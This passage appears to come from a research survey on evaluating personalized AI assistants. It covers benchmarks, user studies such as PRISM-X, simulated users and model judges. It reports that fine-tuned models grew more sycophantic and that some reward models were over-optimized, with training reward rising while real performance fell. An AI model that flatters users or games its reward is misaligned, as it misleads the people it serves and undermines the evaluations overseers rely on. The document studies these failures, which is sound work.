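| PersonalRewardBench | People's votes and ratings on Chatbot Arena and PRISM | 854 people and 18,043 pairs |
| Personalized RewardBench | Written lists of what a user wants from an answer | 2,830 pairs, one per user |

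*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) simulates each user by drawing random weights for ten existing reward models and scoring responses by the weighted sum of the models' scores. A setting controls how varied the users are. At one extreme, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, and at the other, everyone has almost the same tastes. With the settings tested, a majority of users agreed on the best response for only about half the prompts. When a reward model was instead asked to judge as people with various descriptions, a majority agreed on about 90% of prompts.

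An evaluator can give simulated users as many choices as needed and check a method's estimates against their true weights, which is impossible with people. But these users always choose by a weighted sum and never contradict themselves, which favors methods that assume a weighted sum. Their preferences are also combinations of scores from ten reward models, so they include any flaws the ten models share. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that the simulation closely resembles human behavior. Good results show that a method can learn this kind of preference, but they don't show whether people have it.

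Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from real people's choices. They kept people with at least five preference pairs, used GPT-4o-mini to select questions on which reasonable users might disagree, and removed pairs on which five model judges all agreed. They also dropped PRISM pairs with nearly equal ratings. The remaining pairs should reveal more about individual tastes than a random sample would, but accuracy on them is a poor estimate of how often a system would be right in ordinary use.

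Removing easy pairs probably also leaves more choices that people would reverse if asked again, which limits the accuracy any system can reach. Suppose people repeat their answers a share a of the time and every pair is equally hard. Even a perfect model's accuracy would then be

highest possible accuracy = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If 68% of answers stay the same when questions are repeated, the limit on prediction accuracy is 80%. Without repeated questions, an evaluator can't tell how much a score of 64% could improve.

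### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) uses questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each with a rubric listing what the asker wants covered. For a bored PhD student wondering whether to tell their supervisor, the rubric includes communicating with the supervisor and finding a middle ground. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one following the rubric and one avoiding it. The benchmark counts the first as the user's choice.

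Five annotators divided the 5,660 answers between them and rated each from 1 to 5. The researchers regenerated answers that annotators criticized, which affected 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. In the final ratings for meeting the rubric, answers that followed it averaged 4.84 to 4.93, depending on the subject area, and the others averaged 1.44 to 1.49.

In Ma and colleagues' ratings, the chosen answers scored 0.27 to 0.67 points higher on factuality, relevance and helpfulness in every subject area, although the paper concludes that the two answers are equally good apart from the rubric. A model that ignores the user could therefore beat chance by picking the better answer. Simple classifiers that used only style, such as the frequency of common function words, also got 61% to 65% right. However, paraphrasing the answers changed six reward models' accuracy by at most 2.1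 points, so those models probably relied mostly on content.

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in any subject area, with 75.94% on lifestyle questions. It scored 75.51% on society and 72.36% on arts. It may have had an advantage over other models because it also wrote the answers.

By default, the models don't see the user's profile, so they have to guess what the user wants from the question alone. A score of 76% therefore mostly measures how often a rubric matches what people generally want. Gemini 3 Flash got 98% to 99% right when it received both the profile and the rubric, so the missing information matters. Ma and colleagues treat the main scores as evidence that current models struggle with personalization, but those scores don't measure whether a model would use a profile well.

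In other experiments in the paper, adding the raw profile (up to ten earlier posts) lowered the accuracy of general reward models. When a separate model first turned the profile into a predicted rubric, accuracy recovered and was often higher than with no profile. For reward models trained for personalization, adding a user summary raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons using Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 5 of 15 using the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. A swap test would show how much of the improvement depends on having the right person's summary.

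The researchers then checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is for producing responses. They used six reward models both to pick the best of 16 responses from a small language model and to train that model by reinforcement learning. Another language model graded the resulting responses against the rubrics.

| Reward model | Average benchmark accuracy | Benchmark rank | Rank when picking responses | Rank when training the model |
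|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation between the benchmark and the results is 0.26 for picking responses and 0.37 for training. The correlations for the two parts of PersonalRewardBench are lower, ranging from 0.03 to 0.14. But six models in random order would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Without InternLM2 1.8B, which came last on the benchmark but second in both uses, the correlations would rise to 0.70 and 0.90.

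Ma and colleagues call the benchmark a faithful predictor and defend the rankings by pointing out that each accuracy comes from hundreds of pairs. More pairs make the estimate of each model's accuracy more precise, but they don't make up for having only six models. The benchmark did identify the best of the six, which is encouraging but could easily be luck.

### From good predictions to good responses

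The link is weak partly because of over-optimization, which a benchmark with a fixed set of replies can't detect. Training with two of Ma and colleagues' six reward models, which had accuracies of about 66% and 67%, produced models that met the rubrics less well on average than the original model did.

The same thing happens without personalization. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of models trained on it. *R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy. Training reward rose steadily with both, but performance collapsed for the model trained on one of them.

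Rezk and colleagues tested the link directly by comparing generated text with what the user wrote. In their benchmark, Pref-LaMP, a model writes the title of a research paper from its abstract, in the author's style. They used reward models to guide Qwen2.5 7B one token at a time, then measured how many words the generated title shared with the real one. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Accuracy at ranking titles | Word overlap with the real title |
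|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| Second pooled reward model, which averages over tokens | 84.7% | 38.9 |
| LoRE, a personal reward model | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Similar examples from the user in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

A 19-point difference in reward model accuracy did not change the titles, while two reward models with nearly the same accuracy produced very different ones. Scoring the titles with the reward models themselves would have hidden this. One pooled model scored its own guided titles above the unguided ones 99.8% of the time, although the guided titles were slightly less similar to the real titles.

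Ranking accuracy may still be useful despite these results. The rejected title in each Pref-LaMP pair belongs to a different paper with a similar abstract, so a model can often reject it as off-topic without having learned the author's style. Word-overlap metrics also penalize a good title that uses different words. Token-by-token guidance requires reward models to score unfinished text, which is harder than scoring a complete reply.

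Personal scorers look more useful for choosing between complete responses. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) generated up to 64 candidates per prompt and compared the selected ones with the user's own writing. A personal ranking model was the best selector on all nine datasets and improved as the number of candidates grew, while general reward models stayed flat or got worse on most of the short-text tasks. Some of the personal model's advantage may come from knowing the task rather than the user. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) helps test this by including a pooled model trained on the same kind of data. A per-user model that also estimated its uncertainty improved steadily with more candidates, but the pooled model and an ordinary per-user model did not.

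An assistant can also recall a preference and fail to act on it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences. They first checked whether a system could recall a preference, then, in a separate session, gave it a task where the preference mattered. An assistant might recall a peanut allergy when asked about allergies and still recommend pad thai with crushed peanuts. Even the best systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences they recalled, and they did worst on preferences related to health and therapy. An evaluator who tested only recall, or only the ability to predict choices, would miss these failures.

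A correct prediction also doesn't mean that the user liked the reply. If Ben has to choose between the rambling reply and the full guide, a perfect model predicts the rambling reply, which scores 0.32 against the guide's 0.27. He would have been much happier with the single line, but it wasn't an option.

### How strongly the user prefers a reply

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, whether the user barely noticed the difference or found one reply useless. Suppose two systems predict ten of Ana's choices, and she has also rated the replies from 0 to 100. System A makes one mistake, on a pair where she rated her choice 60 points higher. System B makes two, on pairs where the gap was 2 points. The evaluator can calculate the average rating lost by following each system's predictions:

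average loss = (sum of the rating gaps in the mistaken pairs) / (number of pairs)

| System | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 6.0 points |
| B | 80% | 0.4 points |

A has higher accuracy, but Ana would be better off with B. An evaluator can calculate this from PRISM's ratings, but PersonalRewardBench turns those ratings into choices, so an 11-point gap counts the same as a 90-point gap. People use rating scales differently, so an evaluator who averages losses over several users should first divide each person's ratings by their standard deviation.

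An evaluator who has only the user's choices can at least check the system's confidence with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to the user's actual choice. The loss is 0.80 when the system gave the wrong reply a probability of 0.55, and it rises to 4.61 when that probability was 0.99. Log loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, but confidence isn't quite the same as strength of preference. Ana might hardly care about typos but always choose the reply without one, which makes her choice easy to predict.

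## Testing with the users themselves

The most direct way to find out whether an assistant captures Ana's preferences is to have her compare its replies with alternatives, without knowing which is which. This tests what the assistant actually writes, rather than stored replies. Such tests are rare. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 personalization papers from ACL 2025, a leading language processing conference, and found that only two included studies with real end users.

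Having other people judge on a user's behalf is easier than asking the user. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), three volunteers read a stated preference and two anonymous outputs, then picked the output that better fit the preference. Their votes can show that a response matches a description, but not that the person described would like it.

### Setting up the comparison

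In a within-person design, every participant tries every system. Some people rate everything highly, and comparing each participant's ratings only with their own other ratings removes that difference. This matters most when participants are asked what they would pay. In PRISM-X, by Kirk and colleagues, after accounting for models, topics and technical errors, differences between people made up 62% of the remaining variation in what participants would pay, compared with 23% for ratings.

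The meaning of a win depends on the alternatives, and the baselines from the prediction tests work here too. For a model that takes weights, Ana could compare replies written with her own weights, with another user's, and with the best shared weights. She could also compare replies written with weights close to her own, to see whether a small adjustment suits her better.

To keep the test blind, the evaluator hides the systems' names and removes remarks such as "since you like short answers" from the responses. Shuffling the positions and assigning new labels each round keeps a bad experience with "Model A" from affecting the next round. Participants should also write their own prompts, because Ana's taste in bean recipes may be weak evidence of what she prefers on the questions she usually asks.

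A drawback of showing systems side by side is that the quality of one affects how users rate the others. Technical errors in PRISM-X let the researchers measure this effect. Each model that failed to produce a first reply raised the ratings of the working models by 1.7 points out of 100, more than the difference between the two best models in the study.

Users can judge an assistant after its first reply or after a whole conversation. First replies are easier to compare fairly because every system has answered the same prompt, but they don't reveal whether an assistant becomes repetitive or drifts from what the user wanted. In later turns, the user's own messages differ between systems, so a conversation may go well partly because of what the user chose to ask. A study can collect both judgments with little extra effort.

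### Choosing a measure

Rankings don't show how strong a preference is, and people use rating scales differently. Willingness to pay instead measures the strength of a preference in money. PRISM-X used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, in which people bid for a subscription without knowing its price. If the bid is at least as high as the price, they get the subscription and pay the price, not the bid. Suppose a week's access is worth $4 to Ana. If she bids $2 and the price is $3, she misses a deal that would have left her $1 better off. If she bids $6 and the price is $5, she overpays by $1. Her best bid is therefore $4. This reasoning depends on real purchases, but nobody in PRISM-X received a subscription.

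Evaluators can measure behavior, such as how many messages a person sends, without asking users extra questions, but it is hard to interpret. A person might send five messages because they are enjoying the conversation or because the first four answers didn't address what they asked.

### PRISM-X

For PRISM-X, 530 of the original PRISM participants, born in 52 countries, returned about two years after rating responses for that dataset. Each compared four models:

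- the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, as its developer released it
- a pooled model, the same model fine-tuned on all PRISM participants' preferences together
- a personal model, fine-tuned on the same data with a learned string of numbers for each participant
- a prompted model, which received a written description of the participant (half the participants got an 8B version and half a 70B version)

Each participant completed four rounds. Three used the original study's topics, which were anything the participant liked, their values, and something controversial. The fourth used a new topic, emotional wellbeing. In each round, the participant wrote one prompt and picked a favorite from the four models' replies. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking, rating and bidding for them. The table shows the results, with the last three rows relative to the base model.

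| Measure | Personal | Pooled | Base | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite first reply | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Rating (0–100) | +5.8 | +4.3 | 0 | −3.6 |
| Weekly price | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | $0 | −$0.22 |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the base model on every measure, including on the new topic. The personal model's lead over the pooled one is much less certain. According to a model fitted to the full rankings, people would prefer the personal model to the pooled model in 51% of comparisons (95% interval 49% to 53%) and to the base model in 59%. Of the four differences between the personal and pooled models in the table, only the 1.5-point difference in ratings remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

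Even that difference depends on how the researchers handled technical errors, which affected about 7% of conversations and were most common with the pooled model. The main analysis adjusts for them statistically. Excluding rounds with errors shrinks the difference to 0.7 points, and excluding participants who encountered any shrinks it to 0.4. Both are within the margin of error.

The comparison may understate the value of personal data because the pooled model had trained on these same people's ratings. Kirk and colleagues point out that if participants returned with the same topics and style, the pooled model may already have learned what they like on those topics. A swap test, which gives the personal model a stranger's string of numbers, would have been a useful fifth option. PRISM-X also didn't include a model that takes explicit weights, so it can't show whether people prefer replies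 generated with their own weights.

The poor result for prompting may not apply to current chatbots. The researchers used small models and simple prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with leading models.

### Length, flattery and the feeling of being known

Much of the fine-tuned models' advantage came from longer replies. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, versus 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 1.57. Adjusting for length reduced the personal model's odds of providing the favorite first reply, relative to the base model, from 1.46 to 1.14, and the pooled model's from 1.31 to 1.02.

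Kirk and colleagues take the advantage the personal model keeps after adjusting for length as a sign that it learned more than a preference for length. But in the rankings after the conversation, the two models had the same adjusted odds, 1.19, so the advantage that remained there didn't require personal data. The adjustment could also hide real personalization. If the model had learned that Ana likes long answers, adjusting for length would remove part of what it got right.

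Fine-tuning also made the models more flattering. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, and the fine-tuned models scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise), 0.63 higher on acting like a friend, and 0.46 higher on giving specific answers. With length and the other traits held constant, participants' ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 points higher for sycophancy, and 1.1 points higher for acting like a friend.

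Participants also said which first reply felt most personalized to them. The pooled model's reply had 1.51 times the base model's odds of being chosen, although the pooled model had no information about who was asking. The prompted model had a description of the participant, but its reply had only 0.80 times the base model's odds. In 79% of rounds, people named the same reply as their favorite and as the most personalized. People seem to answer this question by naming the reply they like, so an evaluator shouldn't use it to check whether personalization worked.

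The measures of preference only partly agreed. The model with the highest rating also had the highest bid 72% of the time. Explicit judgments agreed with behavior, such as which model a person wrote to first, 30% to 39% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four models. Participants were told to talk to all four models, which probably made their behavior less informative than it would be in ordinary use.

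Stated preferences seemed more stable. When participants saw the description of an ideal assistant they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed it still represented them. But agreeing with one's own words is easy, and 47% edited the description when invited to.

### The same experiment with simulated users

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant, using that person's demographics, description of an ideal assistant and statement of values. In one version, the simulated user read the real participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations first. The comparison covers 1,855 rounds.

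| Who ranked the models | Correlation with people's overall scores for the models | Same top model as the participant | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user reading real conversations | 0.99 | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| Simulated user holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| The participant, judged by their own ratings | – | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones.

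The overall scores can match well even when individual predictions are poor, because mistakes about different people cancel out. The high correlations are also based on only four models. The simulated users who read real conversations ranked the personal and pooled models in reverse order, and this comparison matters most for personalization.

Predictions for individuals were barely useful when the simulated users held their own conversations. The personal model came first about 31% of the time in the fitted rankings, so predicting it in every round would have been almost as accurate as the simulation, which was right 32.3% of the time. Starting the simulated conversations with the participant's real opening prompt didn't help.

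The 68.8% in the last row is the study's ceiling, the best result the researchers would expect from a simulation. They calculated it by turning each participant's four ratings into a ranking and comparing that with the ranking the participant had just given in the same round. This is a sensible benchmark, but it could be too high because people may remember their rankings and rate the models to match, which would make them look more consistent than they would a week later. It could also be too low because ranking and rating are different tasks, and small slips on a slider can change the order.

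A good predictor could also exceed this ceiling because, as with repeated pairwise choices, both of a person's answers can contain mistakes. If Ana names her true favorite 82% of the time and each of the other three models 6% of the time, two of her answers match only 68% of the time (0.82² + 3 × 0.06²). A simulation that always named her true favorite would match 82% of her answers. Repeating some of the comparisons several days later would give a better estimate of her consistency.

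The simulated users also behaved unlike the people they represented. Those that held their own conversations ranked the first model in their input best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2% of the time. People slightly favored the last position, ranking it best 28.6% of the time. The simulated users favored familiar policy debates such as remote work, while people also raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, and recent news. The simulated users also wrote polished messages, praised the assistant more and repeated details from their profiles.

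These differences changed how the tested models behaved. When real users became more flattering, the fine-tuned models tended to become more flattering too, but when simulated users did, the models became slightly less flattering. A simulation could therefore miss flattery that escalates between real users and models. Better simulations are likely possible, since GPT-4o is now an old model and this simulation used it in a simple way.

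### Interviews that reveal unexpected problems

A blind comparison shows which system people prefer, but it may not reveal the preferred system's flaws. Balepur and colleagues looked for such flaws in MyScholarQA, a research assistant they built. It infers a researcher's profile from papers the researcher selects. When the researcher asks a question, it proposes ways to tailor the answer, then writes a report with citations.

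In a first evaluation with simulated users and model judges, the system's reports beat those of the assistant it was built on for quality and for following instructions. Then 21 computer scientists who already used similar tools each brought five papers and three questions to 90-minute interviews. They thought aloud as they corrected their profiles, chose among the proposed changes and rated the reports.

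The participants were satisfied with 73% of what they judged, and their complaints about the rest revealed nine common problems that the earlier tests had missed. The most common complaint about profiles was that they used terms that didn't fit the person's field. Other profiles applied a finding from one paper to all of the person's work. Many proposed changes were so narrow that they would have excluded useful material, and reports were often too vague. Some problems would be hard to detect without asking the participants. For example, a profile could include an accurate statement about something the researcher didn't care about.

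The researchers then tested whether four model judges could predict the complaints. For each output that a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right 67% of the time. None of the judges did significantly better than that, even when given the papers and other context the users had seen. Changing the number of examples or simplifying the question made little difference.

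This result is less decisive than it sounds because the samples were small. The researchers tested the judges on problems with at least 50 examples. With only 50, a judge would need to get about 40 right to beat the 67% baseline at the usual significance level, and more after correction for multiple tests, so a somewhat useful judge could fail.

The interviews also can't show how much personalization helped, because the participants didn't compare MyScholarQA with a version without their profiles. In an earlier study with five people, all preferred its personalized reports to generic ones, but they liked the personalized suggestions for tailoring an answer about as much as the generic ones. Interviews are therefore most useful before a blind comparison, when developers can still fix the problems and add the missing qualities to the list of objectives.

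### When people like what doesn't help them

All these studies measure whether users approve of an answer, but users can approve of an answer that doesn't help them. Ben may prefer a one-line answer about kidney beans that leaves out the soaking time, and he would discover the problem only after cooking them. The evaluator could ask him to rate the answer again after the meal. A delayed rating may still come too soon for advice whose results take months to appear.

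Flattery is a particular risk for personalized systems, because a model that learns from Ana's ratings will learn to agree with her if she rates agreement highly. PRISM-X found that people rewarded sycophancy, but it didn't follow them long enough to see whether sycophancy harmed them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect its title describes. Its longest study randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where agreement could do harm.

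Using an assistant can also change what people want. In experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), one short conversation with an AI about their emotions made people more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been brief. The researchers therefore ran a month-long study with OpenAI in which people used an AI every day.

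A successful test is harder to interpret when users' preferences change. Suppose Ana receives short answers for three months, gets used to them and then prefers them in a blind comparison. The assistant now matches her preferences partly because using it changed them.

A short test could overrate an assistant that makes a good first impression and underrate one that takes time to set up. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that new tools may get higher ratings because they are new. It also describes a study in which people found a tool more useful after they had learned to customize it.

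### What a longer study would measure

A longer study could run for several months and randomly assign each person to a personal model, a pooled model or a personal model with a stranger's profile. Random assignment is essential because people who use an assistant heavily may differ from those who don't. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week chatbot study in which the assigned type of chatbot had no significant effect on people's outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbots more had worse outcomes, but this doesn't show that the extra use caused the worse outcomes.

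The study would need several kinds of measurement:

| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Approval | Regular blind comparisons on the person's own prompts |
| Benefit | Task results, mistakes, time spent, and ratings after the person has acted on the advice |
| Changing preferences | The same set of comparisons at the start and end |
| Effects on the rest of life | Wellbeing, satisfaction with other people, and willingness to hear disagreement |

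The group using the pooled model shows how much tastes change without personalization. If only the people with personal models come to prefer what their assistant already does, the assistant has probably influenced them. Researchers should decide beforehand which changes count as harmful, since people who ask an assistant for more advice may be learning from it or becoming dependent on it.

Long studies lose participants. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, completed a second survey about a year after the first. About 35% of the original PRISM participants returned for PRISM-X. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) adds that people may use an assistant differently when they know researchers are recording them.

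Dropout can make a system appear to improve. If half of 100 participants rate the assistant 80 and the other half rate it 40, the average is 60. If 30 of the dissatisfied users then leave, the average among those who remain rises to 69, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers should therefore report how the people who left had rated the assistant, and try to contact them for the final comparison even if they have stopped using it.

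## Using model judges and simulated users in place of people

Studies with real users take a lot of time and money, so researchers often use a language model in place of the user. A model judge predicts which finished response the person would prefer, while a simulated user, like those in PRISM-X, can also hold the conversation. Either can produce thousands of judgments overnight, but they are useful only if they match what the person would have said.

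### What information the substitute gets

A judge standing in for Ana might receive any of these, from least to most informative:

| Kind of information | Example |
|---|---|
| Persona | "Nurse, 41, two children, enjoys cooking" |
| Rubric | "Gives exact times; explains why each step matters" |
| Past choices | Eight earlier pairs of replies, marked with the one she picked |
| Past choices with reasons | The same pairs, plus "I picked this one because it told me how long to boil them" |

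A persona is easy to collect but may have little to do with the question. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, call this persona sparsity. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't help much in predicting what they like to drink.

*PrefDisco* (2025) writes a rubric for each attribute based on the user's preferred level, from 1 to 5. If a user prefers simple terminology (level 2), a reply in plain language throughout scores 5 and one full of jargon scores 1. The judge doesn't have to infer what the user wants, but if the level is wrong, every score based on it will be wrong too.

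Past choices show what the person preferred, but the judge must infer the reasons. For *PersonaJudge*, people supplied these reasons by watching a replay of their own session and explaining each decision aloud.

### Learning a rubric from the user's writing

A rubric can also come from the user's own texts. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents PARL, in which a language model reads these texts and proposes criteria that each cover a single feature. PARL then checks each criterion against the texts and keeps it only if a large enough share of them meet it, or all of them in the strictest setting. A new response's score is the share of the remaining criteria that it meets.

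Suppose PARL reads four recipes that Ana has posted and proposes four criteria: her recipes give exact times, explain each step, warn about common mistakes and mention her grandmother. If one of the recipes doesn't mention her grandmother, the strictest setting drops that criterion. A reply that meets two of the three remaining criteria then scores 0.67.

Criteria such as "uses complete sentences" would pass this check for almost anyone. PARL therefore trains the rubric writer to produce criteria that distinguish the user's real text from imitations by personalized models. The training reward uses this quantity:

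separation = product, over all imitations, of 1 / (1 + e^(−κ × (score of real text − score of imitation)))

κ sets how sharply the formula responds to a difference in scores. With κ = 10, if Ana's text scores 0.8 and two imitations score 0.6 and 0.7, the separation is 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.64. If all three texts scored the same, it would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

This is a good way to get specific criteria, but the criteria describe how a person writes, which may not be how they want an assistant to write. Ben might send long emails and still want one-line answers. The training could also favor criteria that detect human writing in general. A swap test would help detect this problem. If Ben's rubric separates Ana's text from the imitations as well as her own rubric does, his rubric isn't personal. The consistency check is also weaker than it sounds, because PARL tests the criteria on the same texts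 it derived them from.

### Three meanings of agreement

A paper that reports high agreement between its judge and people may mean any of three things:

- Agreement with the user: the judge picks the response that the user picked.
- Agreement with outside annotators: the judge picks the response that other people, reading the same profile, guess would suit the user.
- Agreement on a rubric: the judge and the annotators reach the same verdict when they apply the same written criteria.

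Model judges often agree with outside annotators. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) built profiles from social media posts and had nine computer science students choose the more personalized and useful of two responses for each profile. Their judge agreed with the students' majority 90% of the time. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) report 89% agreement between model judges and graduate students on which coding answer would suit an invented persona, such as a beginner. The study used only comparisons on which at least two model judges already agreed, and the 89% figure comes from ordinary benchmark prompts. On the few prompts rewritten for the persona, agreement was low, and the researchers call that result inconclusive.

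Model judges can agree just as closely with people when both apply the same rubric. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), six annotators used the judge's criteria to score 34 records for each of three measures, and agreed with the judge 71% to 97% of the time. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), the judge and two annotators rated the severity of errors using identical guidelines. Their weighted kappa was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

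None of these comparisons included the user's own judgment. If Ana's profile describes a busy nurse with two children, the judge and the students may all guess that she wants short replies. If the rubric requires replies under 50 words, the judge and the annotators can all count the words correctly. In both cases they would agree perfectly, even though Ana wants the full guide.

Dong and colleagues' results suggest how large this problem could be. They had crowd workers read survey respondents' profiles and guess which of two answers each respondent had given. The majority vote of three workers was right on 63% of 300 questions, and GPT-4 was right on 62%. Suppose a judge and a group of annotators are each right 63% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on only 53% of questions. If they agreed on 90%, as in Li and colleagues' study, they would both be wrong on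 32% of all questions.

Li and colleagues also tried to predict PRISM participants' own preferences from profiles. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.72. The models were smaller and the profiles contained only categories such as age and birthplace, so this score isn't directly comparable with the 90%, but it does test predictions against the participants' own preferences.

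A judge that receives the same profile or weights as the assistant can't detect a mistake in them.

### Early results with personas

In 2024, Dong and colleagues tested four models as judges of individual preferences, giving them personas and comparing their verdicts with people's own answers. GPT-4 did best overall. Because a persona may not contain the relevant facts, the researchers also asked each model to rate its certainty from 1 to 100, and counted ratings above a threshold of 80 as certain. These are GPT-4's results on questions with two options, where guessing would be right half the time:

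| Data | All questions | Marked certain | Not marked certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 73% | 90% (of 120) | 70% (of 871) |
| US opinion surveys | 63% | 80% (of 480) | 60% (of 2,535) |
| Reactions to news stories | 59% | 100% (of 4) | 59% (of 502) |

Accuracy was at least 80% when GPT-4 rated its answer as certain, but it did so for only 12% of the PRISM pairs. How well the method worked also depended on the model. On the opinion surveys, GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on answers it rated as certain, and Command R+ gave that rating on only two of 3,015 questions. An option to declare a tie was less useful than a certainty rating because the models rarely chose it.

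The PRISM figures may have little to do with the personas. Given only the least important feature of each profile, GPT-4 was still right on 73% of pairs overall, and on 88% of the 92 it marked certain. It was probably picking replies that nearly everyone would prefer. On the opinion surveys, the same change cut overall accuracy to 59% and the number of certain answers from 480 to 10, as expected if the persona mattered. Evaluators should therefore repeat any certainty test without the persona, to check whether the judge's certainty depends on it.

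Dong and colleagues also report that GPT-4 scored 79% and the crowd workers 71% on the questions each answered with certainty. There were only 48 and 42 such questions, respectively, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Judging personalization in real conversations

More recent judges still have trouble with real users' data. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) collected 550 conversations from 50 users in a public chatbot dataset and split personalization into three stages: extracting facts about the user, deciding which facts matter for a new prompt, and using them in a response. Three outside annotators judged each stage in the main study.

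When checking extracted facts, the annotators doubted or rejected more of those from real conversations than from synthetic ones, by about 22 percentage points. The most common problem was overgeneralization, as when a model concluded from one translation request that the user was learning French. Another model-written profile gave a user five years of marketing experience that came from a fictional cover letter. A judge that receives such a profile starts with false information. Many of these errors can be fixed. In a small test on 250 facts, a trained classifier flagged unsupported facts and the model revised them, which raised the annotators' acceptance rate from 58% to over 90%.

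For relevance, each annotator marked about 20% of the facts as ones that should affect the response, while the five models marked 40% to 60%. Average kappa was 0.43 between people, 0.60 between models and 0.30 between a person and a model. Because models agreed with each other more than with people, a second model judge that agrees with the first is weak evidence that either is right. Training a small model on the annotators' judgments also helped at this stage, raising the share of its selections that people also considered relevant from 27% to 61%. Before training, it had marked "the user is creative" as a fact that should affect a basic factual answer.

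To produce personalized responses, the researchers gave the models only facts that most annotators had considered relevant. Even so, people rated the personalized response worse than or equal to a generic one in 54.6% of cases. Every model judge gave personalized responses higher average ratings than people did. The best judge's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.37, and reward models trained on the ratings did no better. Annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.33, so some of the mismatch reflects disagreement between annotators.

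Several model judges also gave higher ratings to responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions made little difference to people, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated responses containing them lower. Across the five models, those that wrote these phrases most often also tended to reward them most as judges (correlation 0.90). Five models are too few to establish this pattern, but the correlation is a good reason not to let a model judge its own personalized responses.

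Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators in this study were guessing what the users would prefer. A user might value a reference to their job that a stranger finds pointless, or find it more intrusive than the stranger does. The 54.6% figure is good evidence against trusting the judges' high scores, but it doesn't show how many of the 50 users would have preferred the generic response.

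### Learning from one person's past judgments

*PersonaJudge* compares its predictions with the judgments of the people it imitates. Thirty-two trained annotators made 4,200 judgments about which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless, with "neutral" as a third option. The judge predicted a person's judgments from one to eight examples of that person's other judgments. The table averages the results over four models and all numbers of examples.

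| Basis for the prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past choices and mouse activity | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past choices and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| The person's most frequent answer, every time | 49.9% | 46.8% |

Including reasons helped more than anything else the researchers added. The best recommended setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight choices and their reasons, reached 58.1% on harmlessness, 9.9 points above the same model without examples, and gained 5.8 points on helpfulness. These gains may be somewhat inflated because the researchers picked this setup from 64 after seeing the results.

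Averaged over all setups, the judge was not significantly better than always predicting the person's most frequent answer. Part of its improvement may have come from learning to answer "neutral", which people did for 44% of the harmlessness pairs but judges without examples did for at most about 2%. The earlier swap test showed that using the person's own examples helps, so the judge did learn a little about individuals.

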